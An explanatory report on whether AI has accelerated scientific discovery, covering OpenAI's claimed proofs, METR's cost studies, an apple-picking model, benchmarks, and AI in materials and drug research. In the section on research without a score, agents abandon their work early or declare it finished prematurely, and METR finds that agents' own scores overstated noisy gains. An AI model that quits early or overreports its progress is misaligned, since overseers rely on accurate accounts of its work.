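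The cost may leave out nearly a year of work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been studying closely related problems using OpenAI's coding agent among other tools. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of their success. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Buckmaster made no accusation, but if the model did benefit from that data, the discovery drew partly on the pair's work.

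OpenAI published a Lean version with the proof, so readers don't have to trust the model's reasoning. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the real problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about the August results. Caution is justified because in October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had actually found existing solutions in papers that Bloom's website did not list.

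In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Many included Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledged that the rest could contain errors. More claims followed, and the checks on the most prominent ones vary.

| Result | Announced | Checks by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | 8 September | A Cambridge team found that the Lean proof differs from the written one, but probably does solve the problem |
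| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | 26 October | Five physicists accepted the Lean proof; the written one is unpublished |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Reports conflict on whether outsiders have confirmed the formal statement |
| Navier–Stokes, with no outside force | 20 November | None, and the team has yet to release a numerical certificate the proof needs |

*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, attributes the Cambridge finding to Anders Hansen's team. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

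Yang–Mills theory underlies the standard description of three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem about it has two parts, and OpenAI claims to have proved only one, that the theory is mathematically sound, which physicists already assumed. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof extends methods that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s", which supports the view that some discoveries needed only more research labour. He also guessed that the other part, for which no such groundwork exists, is "pretty far off".

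Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some of which he says he cannot yet fully explain. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists have certified the proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says nobody outside the team has reported confirming that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis, though the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct.

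Some of these results may still fail, but it would be surprising if all of them did. The Erdős problems alone show that AI can settle questions specialists had worked on for decades.

### Has discovery sped up?

Individual successes do not show whether a whole field has sped up. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) searched public records up to August, before the Navier–Stokes announcement, for changes in the pace of discovery.

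| Field | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software security | Flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August 2026 |
| Software security | Flaws disclosed in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June 2026 |
| Mathematics | New preprints in combinatorics | 377 in January 2026 | 743 in July 2026 |
| Optimisation | Rating gain of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware | about 50 Elo a year since 2013 | no acceleration |

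METR concluded that the discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply, that mathematics had probably accelerated, and that optimisation showed no clear change in any of seven data series. Ease of checking cannot explain the difference on its own, since a computer can score a faster algorithm at least as easily as a security flaw. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on looking for flaws, that some problems suit language models better, or that companies keep their best algorithms secret. Optimisation may also have fewer improvements left to find. Programmers have been tuning the chess engine Stockfish for years, for example, whereas old software contains many flaws nobody had looked for.

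The counts also exaggerate the gain in value. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI had low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, the number of flaws disclosed rose 45 per cent in the first half of 2026, while the number attackers are known to have exploited rose 10 per cent. Attackers often take months to exploit a flaw, so that gap may narrow.

Preprints are an even weaker measure. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) counted figures, tables and theorems in a sample of papers and found no sign that papers contained more results than before November 2022. He published in June, just as use of AI in mathematics was starting to rise rapidly. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August, but only 6 per cent credited it with a substantial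 contribution to the research.

### What another dollar buys

Few studies have directly measured how much discovery extra spending produces. METR (2026) did so in July using what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI agent would make equal progress on a problem. The agent would make more progress than the person only when the budget is smaller than this.

METR chose the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Since 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. To estimate the cost of this work, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods suggested that each 1 per cent gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

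METR then had six models try to improve on a record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 on each. The agents' own scores showed progress in every case, but much of it was noise. When METR ran the solutions again, two older models showed no improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent, which gave them horizons of $3,300 and $2,300 respectively. People would have gained about 4 per cent for $10,000.

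Most of Opus 4.8's gain came early. Its curve meets the human one at $3,300, so it must have gained about 1.3 per cent by then. The next $6,700 added only about 0.2 points. The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes and judged that 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's came from ideas worth adopting. He described most of them as "fiddling with knobs".

The horizons themselves are rough, because they depend heavily on the price of human progress.

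| Human cost of a 1 per cent gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR probably underestimated that price, since it left out much of the reading and thinking behind each record. The agents also wasted money. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most bills, because the agents had constant use of 32 chips. With cheaper experiments, the agents would have made their gains for less money, but the gains would not have been much larger.

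### Picking apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for this pattern. They compare an agent to a robot in an orchard that picks quickly but can't reach the top branches. A person is slower but can reach every apple. The share of apples left on the trees is:

remaining = λ × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on the robot, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. Only people reduce the last term.

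Suppose the robot can reach 40 per cent of the apples and picks ten times as fast as people for the same money. With rates of 1 per $1,000 for the robot and 0.1 per $1,000 for people, the model gives these results.

| Budget | Picked by the robot alone | Picked by people alone | Picked by the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% | 52% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% | 71% |
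| $20,000 | 40% | 86% | 89% |

The expenditure horizon, the amount of spending at which the robot and the people do equally well, is just over $5,000. The best plan is to spend the first $1,800 on the robot and the rest on people. A second identical robot would add almost nothing because it could reach only the same branches. AI of a fixed ability therefore gives progress a single boost, and another boost requires more capable AI, represented here by a taller robot.

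Astra's record on the Erdős problems looks much like this. It solved some problems every time and most never, and the next AI model solved a new batch. The fit is loose, because Astra solved three problems only sometimes, and in Cunningham and Shetty's model these would be apples that the robot can reach but often misses. Their model also leaves out ways in which people and agents help each other, such as when a human idea opens up new easy improvements for agents. Their estimates of how far agents could reach in early 2026 range from a week to a month of professional work.

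Records in the NanoGPT contest support the idea that some discoveries are harder to reach than others. In an April note, METR (2026) graded the first 77 records by how obvious each idea was. One of the least obvious is Muon, a new training method that cut training time by 21 per cent and that developers have since used in much larger models. By contrast, two of the AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe, a faster library call and a merger of two steps on the chip, each saved about 1 per cent.

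Shallow improvements can still be good value. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a similar problem for two days using a single chip. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that together cut training time by 11 per cent. Renting the chip at $2.50 an hour would have cost $120, not including the charge for running the agent.

### A scaling law for discovery?

The 2025 paper *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* was far more optimistic about returns. It described ASI-Arch, a group of AI agents that proposed, programmed and tested new designs for language models. It reported that 1,773 experiments, using 20,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), produced 106 designs that beat the best human ones of their type. The number of such designs rose roughly in a straight line with compute, which the paper presented as the first scaling law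 for scientific discovery.

Each design took about 190 GPU-hours to find, or some $470 at $2.50 an hour, and the hundredth took about as much computing as the tenth. The straight line counts designs that pass a fixed standard, so it does not show that improvements stay equally easy to find. If 6 per cent of experiments pass, ten times as many experiments produce ten times as many passes, even if the best design hardly improves. The same thing happens in a search through thin-tailed ideas, where exceptionally good ones are very rare.

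A law of discovery would have to relate compute to the size of the improvement, and independent researchers would have to confirm it. The ASI-Arch result came from one search on small models, which the paper's own team ran and scored. As far as is publicly known, nobody else has repeated it.

More recent tests measure performance, with mixed results. In *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with experts at choosing and running experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts at lower cost on four tasks. The model's and experts' curves never crossed within the budgets observed, so the model had no expenditure horizon. That is a striking change in three months. But *TasteVal* measures progress from a naive starting point, which leaves many easy improvements to find, whereas METR's agents started from a program that dozens of people had already improved.

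*Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI agents make AI software run faster, compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that used the same total compute. The long run won 9 of 12 comparisons, including all four on complete systems. Extra spending therefore seems to achieve more when an agent builds on its earlier work than when it starts over, at least on large tasks.

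In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a model, and those that used more did not produce models that people preferred. One agent used 19 GPU-hours and outdid two that used nearly the full allowance. Because there were only ten agents, each built on a different model, the result mainly shows that skill varied more than GPU use did. It doesn't show what the same agent would have gained from more GPU-hours.

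### Research without a score

All these tests give the agent a number to improve or a statement to prove. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents two research questions and several days to produce a paper. Human teams had already answered both questions in papers not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The human teams reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

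More money would not have helped, because both runs used less than half of their budget for running the model. One agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It did not look for another, although it had 110 hours left. The other agent declared its work finished seven hours early, soon after its own automated reviewer responded.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents misjudge how much they can do in a few hours because they learned from records of human work. If that is the cause, better training or simple reminders might fix it. METR already uses such reminders to keep its agents working. But reminders would not necessarily have produced a seventh approach. Two case studies are also too few to show how common the problem is. The original authors knew their own answers, which may have made them harder to satisfy but also better able to notice mistakes.

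### Enzymes, materials and drugs

It is often hard to tell what AI contributed when a result has to be checked in a laboratory. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Nobody can usefully estimate the cost of Claude's discovery without deciding how much of those four years of work to include.

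Materials science has produced the largest claims. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth trying to make. A computer can easily estimate a crystal's stability, but someone still has to make the crystal to find out whether it exists and is useful. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once.

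That same month, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley called A-Lab reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. A group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined its measurements and concluded that it had made no new materials. The robots did make samples faster, but the automated software used to identify them had misread many of the X-ray patterns. About two-thirds of the products were probably known compounds with their atoms in a less orderly arrangement.

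MIT has reviewed an economics paper that reported large benefits from AI in ordinary industrial research, and wanted it withdrawn from public discussion. Its figures are therefore no evidence for or against the value of AI in materials research. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, had reported in the paper that scientists with an AI tool discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, drew on the result, and a reader pointed out MIT's review.

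The most encouraging AI-discovered drug is rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial mainly tested safety, and each group had so few patients that the difference could be due to chance. Other candidates have failed, including BenevolentAI's eczema ointment, which in 2023 did no better than a placebo against itching and inflammation.

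In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues counted the early trial results for molecules that AI had helped discover. Between 80 and 90 per cent passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. About 40 per cent passed the second phase, which begins to test whether a drug works, roughly the industry average. The samples were small, but the pattern fits Scannell and Bosley's model. AI helps find molecules that do well on the available tests, and those tests predict safety better than benefit.

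### Kinds of discovery and the cost of checking

The cases differ along two lines, the kind of discovery and the cost of checking a result.

| Kind of discovery | Cost of checking | Record of AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Search of a defined set | Low for proofs and programs, high for crystals and molecules | Open problems solved and many software flaws found; few confirmed new materials |
| Regularities in data | Moderate, since it needs new data | AlphaFold's protein shapes; formulas that fit data better than published ones |
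| New theories | High, with no agreed test | No case comparable to gravity |
| Making technology work | Minutes for training code, years for drugs | Many small gains in software; one promising small drug trial |

The results in mathematics are the strongest evidence against the objection that models can only repeat what people have written. No proof of the Erdős problems existed in August 2026, so Astra cannot have copied one. One of the conjectures it disproved dates from 1931. Bloom had to reinterpret that disproof before he found it natural, which suggests that it was more than a small variation on a familiar argument.

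A narrower form of the objection still holds. People had already stated all these problems using existing concepts, and even the proof about Yang–Mills theory extended an existing programme. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, which many mathematicians consider harder. The orbit experiment, in which a model predicted planets' motion well without learning gravity, concerned this same limitation, and proving an old conjecture does not show that AI has overcome it.

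The view that discoveries get harder to find also holds, but spending on more attempts has to be distinguished from spending on better models. More attempts with the same model soon produce few further gains, in both the Erdős set and the NanoGPT contest. Better models have so far restored the returns each time. The cost of the next discovery therefore includes a share of the cost of training the next model, which no published cost-per-discovery figure includes.

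In materials and drugs, experiments still limit the speed of discovery, as Kelly and Benjamin Jones expected. Jones also expected AI to do best in mathematics and software, and it has. But even there, people can take a long time to check and understand the results. The five physicists took 15 days to convince themselves that the Lean proof about Yang–Mills theory addressed the right problem, and they do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page argument behind it. If mathematicians want to know why a result is true as well as whether it is, a shortage of people who can understand such proofs will limit their progress more than a shortage of proofs.

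On 26 October OpenAI also announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about a standard search problem with many yes-or-no choices. Under the hypothesis, each extra choice multiplies the work in the hardest cases by at least some fixed factor above 1, even for the best possible method. If the disproof is right, better methods can bring that factor as close to 1 as anyone likes, so some searches may be less hopeless than they seemed. Experts were still working out what the result means in late October. It would not make the hardest searches easy, and it doesn't affect the questions that Turing proved no program can always answer.
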